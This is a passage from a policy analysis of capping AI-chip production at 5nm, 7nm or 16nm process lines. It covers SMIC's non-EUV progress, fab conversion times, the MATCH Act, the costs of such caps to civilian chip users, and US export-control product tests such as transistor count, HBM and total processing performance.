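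TSMC had mass-produced 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, so SMIC was following a method known to work. SMIC also had most of the equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their machines when they move between 14nm and 10nm or finer processes.

This overlap defeated an American export rule. From December 2020, officials were to refuse export licences by default for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and finer. Very little equipment apart from EUV machines fits that description. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the United States approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion. A treaty that restricted only machines unique to capped processes would fail in the same way.

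CSIS concludes that in 2021 SMIC needed better operating skills, not necessarily more equipment, to make complex 7nm chips. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7nm yield at about 50% in 2023, while TSMC's early 7nm production had reached 76% in 2017. SMIC also received a good deal of foreign technical advice, which continued after American rules barred US citizens and residents from giving it.

SMIC has since developed a more advanced process, N+3, whose density falls just short of the threshold for a 5nm line. When CSIS published its account, no major international chipmaker had mass-produced 5nm chips without EUV.

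### How much China's scanners could make

Fedasiuk and Torres argue for tighter export controls, and some of their estimates are closer to upper bounds than to forecasts. They calculate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024. ASML shipped 129 worldwide that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion-scanner sales.

They estimate that these 90 scanners could support several million 7nm-class wafers a year, and the arithmetic is sound. If each scanner makes 250 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month, and a 7nm wafer needs 40 to 60 immersion exposures, the 90 scanners could process 2.7 to 4 million wafers a year. But China's actual capacity at 7nm and finer is only 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or at most 720,000 a year. Most of the scanners are presumably used for 28nm chips and memory.

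T.P. Huang, an analyst whom CSIS cites, made a much lower independent estimate. Huang counted only the scanners that SMIC would own by the end of 2023 and found that they could eventually support just over 50,000 wafers a month across 14nm and 7nm combined. Industry sources considered this reasonable.

Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate that a Chinese fab needs 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. Their step counts give a ratio of at most 1.45 if all 80 steps count equally. The higher estimate is plausible if it excludes the coarse layers, which fabs can print on cheaper machines.

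According to a TechPowerUp news item from March 2025, wafers made on SMIC's 5nm-class process cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and yields are as low as 20%. These figures are projections, because SMIC had not yet finished the process. Yield would also depend on die size. If 20% of phone-sized dies worked, the yield formula implies that fewer than 1% of dies three times as large would be free of defects. SMIC would then have to build AI processors from small dies or switch off many faulty blocks.

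Even at a 20% yield on dies as large as the H100's, a 5nm wafer would supply about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with 20 from a 7nm wafer of modern chip designs at a 60% yield. To maximize AI compute, a fab would do better to stay at 7nm until its 5nm yield had improved a lot.

Small production runs are more worrying because they need few scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million dies. At about 50 working dies per wafer, that would take 32,000 wafers, enough to occupy one or two immersion scanners for a year. Inspectors could not rule out production on that scale just by counting the scanners in a large 28nm fab.

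### How long conversion takes

No chipmaker publishes conversion times. The right-hand column below follows SMIC's history, starting with its first 28nm production in 2015. The middle column is a rough estimate for a company that already runs the finer process in another fab and can copy it.

| Conversion | Company that already has the finer process | Company that has to develop it |
|---|---|---|
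| 28nm to 14nm | 1–2 years | about 4 years |
| 14nm to 7nm | 6–12 months | 2–3 years |

Engineers can test individual steps quickly, but they need several full runs of about three months each to find out whether the steps work together. The runs can overlap, so six months is a realistic minimum even when every machine is in place.

Moving from 28nm to 14nm takes longer because the transistors change from flat to finned. The fab needs etching machines that can carve narrow, upright fins of equal height, and deposition machines that can add films a few atoms thick or grow crystal on the fins. It also needs more measuring equipment to check the shape and alignment of each layer. Some of these machines can take a year to arrive, unless the company has stockpiled them.

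The step from 14nm to 7nm mostly requires more machines of the same kinds. Each extra exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measurement, so a fab that bought only scanners would soon run short of other equipment. Foreign suppliers could limit how fast a fab converts. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could produce fewer than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7nm fab. Chinese firms have made progress since, so that figure is probably out of date.

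Companies sometimes plan for conversion from the start. A Chinese news outlet reported in 2021 that a Shanghai fab would begin at 28nm and later move to 14nm, with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis alleged in 2023 that SMIC was buying equipment for 28nm and secretly using it for 7nm. CSIS's sources disagreed about this. One called the diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false.

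Conversion reduces the number of wafers a fab can make. If a 28nm wafer needs 8 immersion exposures and a 7nm wafer needs 40, scanners that can process 40,000 wafers a month at 28nm could process only 8,000 at 7nm. At 12 to 20 H100-equivalents per wafer, the converted fab would supply 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Without conversion, the same fab could supply about 960,000 H100-equivalents a year by making adapted TPUs at 28nm. So unless it buys more scanners, conversion would at most double its output of AI compute. The larger benefit would be that 7nm chips need far less electricity for the same work.

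### What this means for each line

The table shows the most important conversion for each line. The compute figures are the middle estimates for each process, and the H100 represents 5nm-class chips.

| Line | Conversion across the line | H100-equivalents per wafer, before and after | Machine that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | 7nm to 5nm-class | 20 → 38 | EUV machine, except in China |
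| 7nm | 14nm to 7nm | 9 → 20 | None |
| 16nm | 28nm to 14nm | 2 → 9 | None |

EUV becomes the cheaper option somewhere between 7nm and 5nm. Fedasiuk and Torres value the 90 immersion scanners at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each, and each can process about 300 wafers an hour. An EUV machine that cost $200 million and processed 200 wafers an hour would be four or five times as expensive per exposure, so it would roughly break even on a layer that needs four immersion exposures. Each extra exposure also requires etching, cleaning and measurement, so EUV is probably cheaper for that layer.

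Tracking EUV machines helps inspectors enforce a 5nm line. ASML knows where it has delivered every EUV machine, so a treaty body could keep a complete register. Outside China, a fab without EUV is very unlikely to be making 5nm-class chips in quantity. A fab with EUV might still be exempt, as one running TSMC's 6nm process would be, so inspectors would need to measure its wafers. In China they would have to measure wafers at every advanced fab, because SMIC has come so close to the threshold without EUV.

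A line drawn at 7nm is the easiest to cross, since fabs on either side of it use nearly the same machines. Most of the world's 16/14/12nm capacity belongs to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which already know how to run finer processes. These companies and SMIC could probably convert a fab in less than a year. If inspectors visited only once a year, a company could convert a fab between visits.

A 16nm line leaves more time, because companies need one to four years to convert a 28nm fab. Inspectors can also recognise the converted process by the fins on its transistors. But this conversion brings the largest gain in compute per wafer, and there are far more 28nm fabs to watch. SMIC could also install its 7nm process directly in a 28nm fab.

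### Controlling machines by what they can do

Fedasiuk and Torres propose controlling lithography machines by their measured abilities, regardless of the process the buyer declares. Regulators would set thresholds for properties such as wavelength, aperture and alignment accuracy. They would also refuse by default any sale of advanced lithography machines to China, and limit servicing of the machines already there. Those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site.

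Limits on servicing would affect scanners that Chinese firms already own, unlike a ban on new sales. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that buyers could import restricted parts separately and assemble the machines themselves. They want controls to cover vital components too, but prioritize complete machines because assembly would be slow and difficult.

Existing rules cover only part of this. The Netherlands bars exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for some of the more advanced immersion scanners, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection. A licence requirement is looser than a ban because each government decides which applications to approve.

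Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in April 2026 to close the gaps. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) argues that rules aimed at named companies fail because Beijing bypasses them with front companies. The bill would therefore ban sales of key machines to all of China and designate five Chinese chipmakers as restricted. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment has since removed a ban on one type of etching machine.

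The bill would also press allies to adopt the same controls. As introduced, it gave them 150 days before the United States applied its own rules to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representative Baumgartner's June proposal for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), is somewhat more lenient. It allows 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, and the controls would expire after five years.

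The *MATCH Act* (2026) text from Representative Goodlander's office sought a policy of denial for servicing at covered fabs, whereas Baumgartner's version requires a licence. It identifies lithography machines by technical parameters from the American control list, much as Fedasiuk and Torres recommend. It also exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which a 16nm line would cap.

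Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by early December 2026 but could vote on it in the middle of the month. *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (Dagblad010, 2026) puts the chance of rejection at almost nil as long as the bill stays attached to the defence budget. The Dutch trade minister was less sure it would pass (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 4 December the Dutch prime minister announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

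The Dutch government objects mainly to American rules that reach beyond American borders. ASML has more at stake commercially, since it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. According to Stanciuc, its finance chief has also warned that restrictions would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. A treaty body overseeing a production cap could then no longer learn where most scanners were by asking a few foreign suppliers.

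A more basic objection is that ordinary chips need the same machines as advanced ones. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, states that the original ban covered immersion scanners for both advanced and older chips. Under that ban, a company that wanted to make only 28nm car chips in China could not buy the scanners it needed for its finest layers.

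Fedasiuk and Torres reply that their thresholds would cover only machines suited to advanced production. Alignment accuracy is the most promising property for such a threshold, because printing a 28nm layer in one exposure tolerates larger errors than interleaving two patterns at 7nm. But Chinese fabs have already upgraded older ASML machines to make advanced chips, so a threshold would work only if it also covered the parts and software used for upgrades.

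A treaty that included China could hardly deny it immersion scanners, but it could require every member to register its scanners and keep sealed logs of their exposures. In the example above, a fab that moved from 28nm to 7nm would go from 8 immersion exposures per wafer to 40. Inspectors who compared the logs with the wafer count would see the change within weeks. The fab could still make 28nm chips indefinitely under these rules.

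## What a cap costs civilian chip users at each node

Most of the wafers made on each capped process go into phones, computers, cars and other ordinary products. The cost of a cap to buyers of those products depends on where the line is set, and even more on whether governments cap all wafers or only AI chips.

### What each process makes

TSMC earned 69.9% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, so its accounts are the best available guide to who uses which process. They don't cover the chips Intel makes for itself.

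| Process | Typical civilian products | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Rough share of wafers used for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm-class and finer | High-end phone, laptop and server processors; the newest driver-assistance chips | 69% | 15–30% |
| 7/6nm | PlayStation 5 and Xbox processors, mid-range phones, 5G equipment, some car chips | 10% | Near zero at TSMC; 6–18% at SMIC |
| 16/14/12nm | Cheap phone processors, car radar, microcontrollers, storage controllers, network and programmable chips | 6% (includes 20nm) | 1–2% |
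| 28/22nm | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips, television chips, phone display drivers, industrial and medical parts | 6% | Near zero |

The first two revenue shares are for the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). The other two come from TSMC's *Operating Results Review* for the fourth quarter of 2025. Many of the products appear in the company's 2025 annual report, in which TSMC counts 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

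A 5nm line covers 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue, a 7nm line 79% and a 16nm line about 85%. These percentages overstate the share of wafers covered, because wafers cost more at finer nodes. In late 2025 the 5nm class brought in 35% of wafer revenue, but at $18,500 a wafer that works out to only about a sixth of the wafers TSMC shipped.

The last column is an estimate because TSMC does not publish AI's share of each process. Its "high-performance computing" category is too broad to use instead, since it includes all processors and graphics chips from notebook class upwards, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturing*. Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026 implies about 50,000 wafers a month. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's AI compute, all AI chip designers together use about 84,000 wafers a month, or 12% to 17% of the wafers at 5nm-class and finer.

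An estimate based on revenue is higher. Nvidia accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (2026). That is about $23 billion, enough to buy 105,000 wafers a month. But some of that money paid for packaging and gaming chips, so the number of AI wafers was lower.

The SMIC range at 7nm includes only Huawei's AI processors. The figure for 16/14/12nm is little more than a guess, based on how few companies still sell AI processors made at those nodes.

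Small differences between processes can put similar products on opposite sides of the line. A 7nm line would cap production of the chip in the PlayStation 5 but not the one in Nintendo's Switch 2, which is made on Samsung's 8nm process.

### Who loses supply first

When wafers run short, a fab favours customers with long-term contracts and those who can pay more. Consumer electronics tends to lose out. For example, DIGITIMES (2026) expected customers to move orders from consumer electronics to other uses in the second quarter of 2026 as foundries raised prices.

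SMIC similarly gave priority to customers in sectors with shortages. Its sales for computers and tablets rose by nearly 40% in one quarter, as did its sales for industry and cars. Sales for phones rose by only 8%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). Demand for phones was also weak, so SMIC's choices explain only part of the difference.

AI companies would get wafers before other buyers. In CSET's pricing model, a 16/12nm wafer costs about $4,000. The AI chips from that wafer could be worth up to $280,000, assuming nine H100-equivalents per wafer and a 2025 price of around $31,000 per H100. Memory, packaging and higher running costs would reduce that value considerably, but an AI company could still pay several times the normal wafer price.

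A cap would also affect civilian users of exempt processes, because AI companies would compete with them for wafers. Under a 7nm line, AI companies that could not get enough 5nm chips would start buying 16/12nm wafers, which the makers of Wi-Fi chips and cheap phones also need.

### Moving a product to an older process

A company that loses its wafer supply under the cap can redesign its chip for an exempt process. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has estimated the cost of designing a complex new chip at roughly $50 million at 28nm, $105 million at 16nm, $300 million at 7nm and $540 million at 5nm. Moving an existing design costs less because much of the software and logic carries over. But engineers have to lay out the circuits again and replace ready-made blocks, such as memory and radio circuits, that work on only one process.

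The work typically takes 12 to 18 months for a consumer product, including about three months for the first wafers. A car chip needs perhaps another year, because the chipmaker has to test it for long periods in heat and cold and the carmaker has to approve it. Medical devices can take longer still if a regulator has to review the change.

Sales volume determines whether a redesign is worthwhile. A $50 million project adds $5 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10 million, but $500 if it sells 100,000. Makers of medical scanners and industrial machines often sell far fewer units than that, so they buy programmable chips, which they configure themselves after manufacture. If the maker of a programmable chip moved it to another process, every customer would have to check its own design again.

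Some products cannot move at all without becoming much worse:

- **Game consoles.** The PlayStation 5's original 7nm processor covers about 300 square millimetres. TSMC's 16nm process is 3.3 times less dense, so the same circuit would need about 1,000, more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Sony would have to split the chip, and existing games would still have to run on it.
- **High-end phones and thin laptops.** The same circuit needs more than twice as much power at 12nm as at 5nm, and a phone has no room for a battery or a cooling system to match.
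- **Battery-powered radio chips under a 16nm line.** TSMC has advertised its 16nm process as using 70% less power than 28nm at the same speed. Going back would roughly triple the power these circuits use.

Most other products could move to 28nm, including storage controllers, television chips and many car controllers. Their makers would need more wafers, because a 16nm chip takes up about twice the area at 28nm. Replacing 40,000 wafers a month would take about 80,000 at 28nm. A growing share of 28nm capacity is in China, so a wafer cap with the line at 16nm could make European and Japanese carmakers more dependent on Chinese fabs.

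### Two shortages for scale

The 2021 chip shortage gives some idea of what missing chips can cost. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and electronics companies took the capacity this freed. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. AlixPartners, a consultancy, estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage and lose $210 billion in revenue.

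That is about $27,000 per vehicle, often for lack of a controller that cost a few dollars. Carmakers could have outbid almost anyone for those chips, but most bought them through parts suppliers and found out too late which ones were missing. They were also small customers. Even in early 2026, chips for cars made up only 4% of TSMC's revenue, compared with 26% for phones, Tom's Hardware reported.

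The Nexperia dispute involved even cheaper parts. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government took control of the company's main decisions at the end of September 2025, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. Honda estimated that it lost about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) in profit, although China began to ease the ban within weeks.

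Both shortages mostly involved chips older than 16nm. A US Commerce Department survey of the industry found that the controllers scarce in the first shortage were made mainly on processes from 40nm to 250nm. Nexperia's parts are simpler still. None of the three lines would cap those wafers, so the two shortages are much better evidence about a line at 40nm or older than about one at 7nm.

A cap could do damage out of proportion to the value of the wafers it removes, because a car needs hundreds of chips and its maker cannot finish it if one is missing. As carmakers adopt radar and driver-assistance chips at 16nm and finer, a line at 16nm or 7nm will expose them to more of this risk.

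### A 10% cut at 16/12nm

Suppose the world can process 400,000 wafers a month on 16/14/12nm, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and a cap with its line at 16nm reduces that by 10%. Nobody publishes how those wafers divide among users, so the split below is an assumption. The cuts follow the pattern of 2026, with consumer electronics losing the most and AI companies losing nothing.

| User | Wafers per month now | After a 10% cut in all wafers | After a 10% cut in AI chips only |
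|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Consumer electronics, Wi-Fi and connected devices | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 or more |
| Phones, PCs and servers | 152,000 | 140,000 | 152,000 or more |
| Network, storage and programmable chips | 100,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 or more |
| Cars, industry and medicine | 40,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 or more |
| Total | 400,000 | 360,000 | up to 400,000 |

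The cut in all wafers takes 40,000 wafers a month from civilian users and none from AI. Makers of cheap consumer devices lose a fifth of their supply. Cars, industry and medicine lose 2,000 wafers a month, which is more than 3 million chips if each wafer holds about 1,600 chips of 40 square millimetres. A 5% shortage would stop production of about 4.6 million cars a year if every car needed chips from this process and carmakers had no stocks. The actual loss would be much smaller, because most cars do not yet depend on 16/12nm and carmakers would pay more to get the last wafers.

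The outcome could also be worse than the table shows, because the same line restricts the finer processes, and AI companies that could not buy enough 5nm wafers would bid for 16/12nm ones. If they bought another 40,000 a month, civilian users would lose about 20% of their wafers in total, and the AI compute made on this process would rise sixfold.

Cutting only AI chips avoids this. It removes 800 wafers' worth of AI chips a month, or about 7,200 H100-equivalents, and leaves those wafers for other customers. Civilian users would have to prove that their chips were not for AI, which would take some time and money. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, says typical commercial chips fall well below the American thresholds for AI chips, so a product test could probably clear most of them quickly.

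### Wafers and memory that a cap could free

A cap on AI chips at the leading processes could even help phone and PC buyers. If AI chips use 84,000 wafers a month at 5nm-class and finer, halving that use would free 42,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds roughly 600 working phone processors of 100 square millimetres, so the freed wafers could supply processors for about 300 million phones a year, a quarter of world sales.

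Phone makers need memory more urgently. HBM is made from the same kind of wafers as ordinary memory. Micron, one of the three HBM makers, has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. As AI companies bought more HBM, less capacity remained for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to serve larger customers. The same month, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that the parts for a phone under $200 cost 20% to 30% more than at the start of the year.

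A cap could free a large amount of memory. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026 equal about 10 million B200 processors, each with 192 gigabytes of HBM. Halving that output would free 960 million gigabytes of HBM, and the wafers used to make it could instead produce about 2.9 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory. At 12 gigabytes each, that is enough for 240 million phones, about a fifth of a year's sales.

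Buyers would not get all of this at once. Memory companies would need months to switch their production lines, and they might prefer to make less and keep prices high. The relief would still help if the shortage lasts as long as the industry expects. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the prevailing view is that a severe capacity crunch in 2027 will continue until the middle or second half of 2028, Ma reported.

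Over several years the benefit would shrink, because AI orders also pay for new fabs. TSMC is currently expanding its 3nm capacity because of follow-on orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to TrendForce. A cap on AI chips would give TSMC less reason to build the next fab, and phone makers would eventually have fewer wafers to buy than they would without the cap.

Leakage would also use up some of the freed memory. Older AI chips need more HBM stacks for the same compute, so a large programme to build them on exempt processes would again compete with phones for memory wafers. A wafer cap would provide none of this relief, because it gives AI companies no reason to release wafers or memory to other users.

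### Who bears the cost by country

Taiwan would lose the most sales under any of the three lines. If a 7nm line reduced TSMC's capped wafers by 10% and prices stayed the same, the company would lose up to $3.7 billion a quarter at its current revenue. But prices would rise, so TSMC might lose little or even gain, and its customers would pay instead.

Most of those customers are American. North American companies provided 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, compared with 9% for Chinese ones. But a company like Apple sells its phones worldwide, so buyers everywhere would pay the higher prices.

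In China, a 5nm line would not affect domestic production, but it would still affect Chinese phone brands that buy 5nm-class chips from TSMC. A 7nm wafer cap would most affect SMIC's customers other than Huawei. Chinese authorities already give Huawei priority and would probably protect production of its AI processors, leaving less capacity for smaller phone and computer designers.

A 16nm line would spread the cost to carmaking countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, and to poorer countries that import all their chips. Many phones that sell for less than about $150 in Africa and South Asia use 12nm processors from Unisoc or MediaTek. A 7nm line would exempt those processors, while a wafer cap at 16nm would make them compete with AI chips for a shrinking supply. A $20 price rise, which matters little to someone buying a $1,000 phone, can keep a family with a $100 budget from buying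 any phone.

These importers would have little say in the decision, because both existing proposals for a cap leave it to chip-producing countries or blocs, at least at first. An agreement could reserve some wafers for cheap phones and medical parts. But inspectors would then have to check what each wafer was for, which a wafer cap is meant to avoid.

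## Adding a product test so that ordinary chips escape the cap

A product test classifies chips by what they contain or can do, so inspectors do not have to ask what each buyer wants them for. The agreement still sets a line at a process node, but wafers made on capped processes count toward the cap only if their chips also meet the test's criterion. An accurate test would exempt about 98% of 16/14/12nm production, so governments could set the line at 16nm without rationing chips for cars and cheap phones.

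American export rules already contain four such tests: transistor count, the presence of HBM, total processing performance and performance density. A treaty could borrow the formulas and thresholds from all four, though the thresholds serve a different purpose.

### Transistor count and memory

The January 2025 foundry rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the first two. It presumes that logic chips at 16/14nm and finer are controlled data-centre chips. One way to overcome this presumption is to show that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packages without HBM get a higher limit of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

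The text gives no figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year. It also gives no higher limit before 2027, so leaving out HBM has not yet helped anyone pass. Treaty drafters should avoid such gaps.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors without seeing the design:

*approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can make × die area in mm²*

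If a package holds several dies, the foundry adds up the transistors on the advanced ones. The formula usually overestimates the count, because few designs pack the whole die as tightly as the process allows. For example, the processor in Microsoft's Xbox Series X covers 360 square millimetres on TSMC's 7nm process. The formula gives 33 billion transistors, but the chip has about 15 billion. In close cases, the rule lets the foundry or packager count the transistors from the layout file with standard design software.

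BIS previously told foundries to be suspicious of packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It lowered this threshold after finding that chips with fewer than 50 billion could still exceed its performance limits. It kept transistor count as a test because foundries and packagers can check it together. Performance is harder to judge from a layout file, and a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the file.

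The rule also defines HBM by a measurement:

*memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory package or stack in mm²*

Memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre counts as HBM, whatever its maker calls it. Each stack on Nvidia's V100 delivers 225 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimetres, or about 2.4 per square millimetre. The memory chips on a gaming card deliver less than 0.5. Ordinary memory bonded directly onto logic, as Wei Shaojun has proposed, would probably count too. But the definition covers only DRAM, which stores data as electric charge. Groq's processor relies on SRAM, so it has no HBM under this test.

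A die that will use HBM must have the contacts for it before leaving the fab. Each HBM stack usually needs at least 1,024 data connections, compared with 32 for a typical gaming memory chip, so an inspector at the fab could look for dense rows of contacts along the edges of the die.

### Processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) measures what the chip can do:

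*TPP = trillion operations per second × bits in each operation*

The calculation uses the chip's peak speed, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is 15,824.

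A limit on TPP alone would encourage designers to split one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Performance density makes that harder:

*performance density = TPP ÷ area in mm² of the logic dies with non-planar transistors*

The strictest American category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second category, which requires licences for fewer countries, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

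The density formula counts only the area of non-planar dies, so it gives no usable result for a 28nm chip, which is planar. That would not matter if the line were at 16nm, because 28nm chips would be exempt anyway, but a treaty that tracked 28nm AI chips would need a different definition of area.

TPP can also be added up across many chips. A rule from November 2026 applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

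### Who vouches for the chip

As BIS first wrote the foundry rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer** states the chip's TPP and performance density. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. Other designers based in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States could qualify as "authorized" if they agreed to extra reporting.
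- **The foundry** packages the chip itself and attests to the transistor count. It has to do this outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
- **An approved packaging company** attests to the transistor count. The original list had 24.

Foundries also send BIS quarterly reports on authorized designers, with product names and quantities, and fill in a questionnaire about each designer. The questions cover, for example, whether the company lacks a website, orders more than its size would justify or pays too much.

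A production cap could not copy the first route. Export controls can rely on Nvidia because they aim to keep chips away from particular buyers. A cap would limit Nvidia's own output, giving the company a reason to describe AI chips as ordinary. The other two routes are more useful, but foundries and packagers also earn more when they make more chips, so inspectors would have to test samples themselves.

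The rule is still in force in December 2026, in a stricter form. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirmed that it was in force in mid-2026, although BIS had stopped enforcing a broader AI chip rule issued a day before it. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave authorized designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. Those that apply in time can keep their status for up to 180 days while they wait.

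The larger change took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) keeps the presumption but gives designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome it. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS has sharply narrowed the approved-packager route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies elsewhere. Korean packagers and Samsung's foundry business could suffer. The change suggests that BIS no longer considers a packager's transistor count sufficient when it doubts who the customer is.

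Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), applicants for some other American licences must certify that their chips fall below set performance criteria and provide supporting data. A treaty body could ask for the same data and then run the chips to check it.

### What chipmakers objected to

In its *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (March 2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected and asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used for AI training. SIA suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, it could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies.

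That narrower exemption would suit a production cap at 16nm. Ten billion transistors take up about 360 square millimetres on TSMC's 16nm process, which is ample for most car and phone chips but less than half the size of a V100. Without the condition about connections, a designer could join several exempt dies to make a large AI chip.

SIA also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS insisted on a limit, SIA proposed 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. That limit is too generous for a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while 600 H100-class dies would supply 600 and even 600 V100-class dies would supply 76. A treaty could still exempt prototypes if it set the allowance in TPP and added up each customer's orders over a year.

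SIA wanted BIS to exclude dummy transistors from the count. These do no computing but help the fab etch and polish the wafer evenly. The rule's layout-file method counts both "active and passive" transistors, so it may include dummy transistors, which could decide a close case.

The other problem is that the foundry needs the approved packager's attestation before it ships the wafer. SIA pointed out that the packager cannot examine the finished package before it exists. Inspectors enforcing a production cap could avoid this by counting chips provisionally at the fab and correcting the count after packaging.

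### Known chips put through the tests

Suppose an unvetted customer ordered each of the chips below, and an approved packager counted the transistors under the original 2025 rule. The gaming chip is the one in Nvidia's RTX 3090, made on Samsung's 8nm process. The car chip is Tesla's 14nm driver-assistance processor, introduced in 2019.

| Chip | Transistors (billion) | HBM | TPP | Performance density | Still presumed an AI chip? | In the strictest performance category? |
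|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car chip (14nm) | 6 | No | 590 | 2.3 | No | No |
| Nvidia V100 (12nm) | 21 | Yes | 2,000 | 2.5 | No | No |
| Groq processor (14nm) | 27 | No | 6,000 | 8.3 | No | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 (8nm) | 28 | No | 2,272 | 3.6 | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 (7nm) | 54 | Yes | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (5nm-class) | 80 | Yes | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The V100 easily escapes the cap, even though OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. It has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so its HBM does not matter, and it falls below the second performance category.

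The gaming chip only narrowly escapes the cap. The quick formula gives 38 billion transistors, which is over the limit, so the packager would have to count from the layout file, which should give about 28.3 billion. If that figure leaves out dummy transistors, an extra 6% from them would put the chip over the limit.

The transistor and performance tests can give different results. Groq's processor has too few transistors to be presumed an AI chip, but it performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, well above the performance limit. It would still be controlled, because overcoming the presumption does not change a chip's actual classification, but a foundry that relied on the transistor count might not realize this.

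The A100 is only 4% above the main TPP limit. If Nvidia slowed it by slightly more than that, it would fall into the second category.

A more serious flaw for a production cap is that an ordinary single-die chip made at 16nm cannot reach the 30-billion-transistor limit. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres, which holds 24 billion transistors at the density of TSMC's 16nm process, though chips full of SRAM can be denser. A treaty that set its line at 16nm and copied this test would therefore exempt most of the AI chips that the 16nm line was meant to cover, and in practice the cap would begin at about 7nm.

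Better designs would make this problem worse. The smaller version of Galileo, the simulated 12nm chip, would have a TPP of 5,184, slightly more than the A100's, but at ordinary 16nm density its die would hold only about 14 billion transistors.

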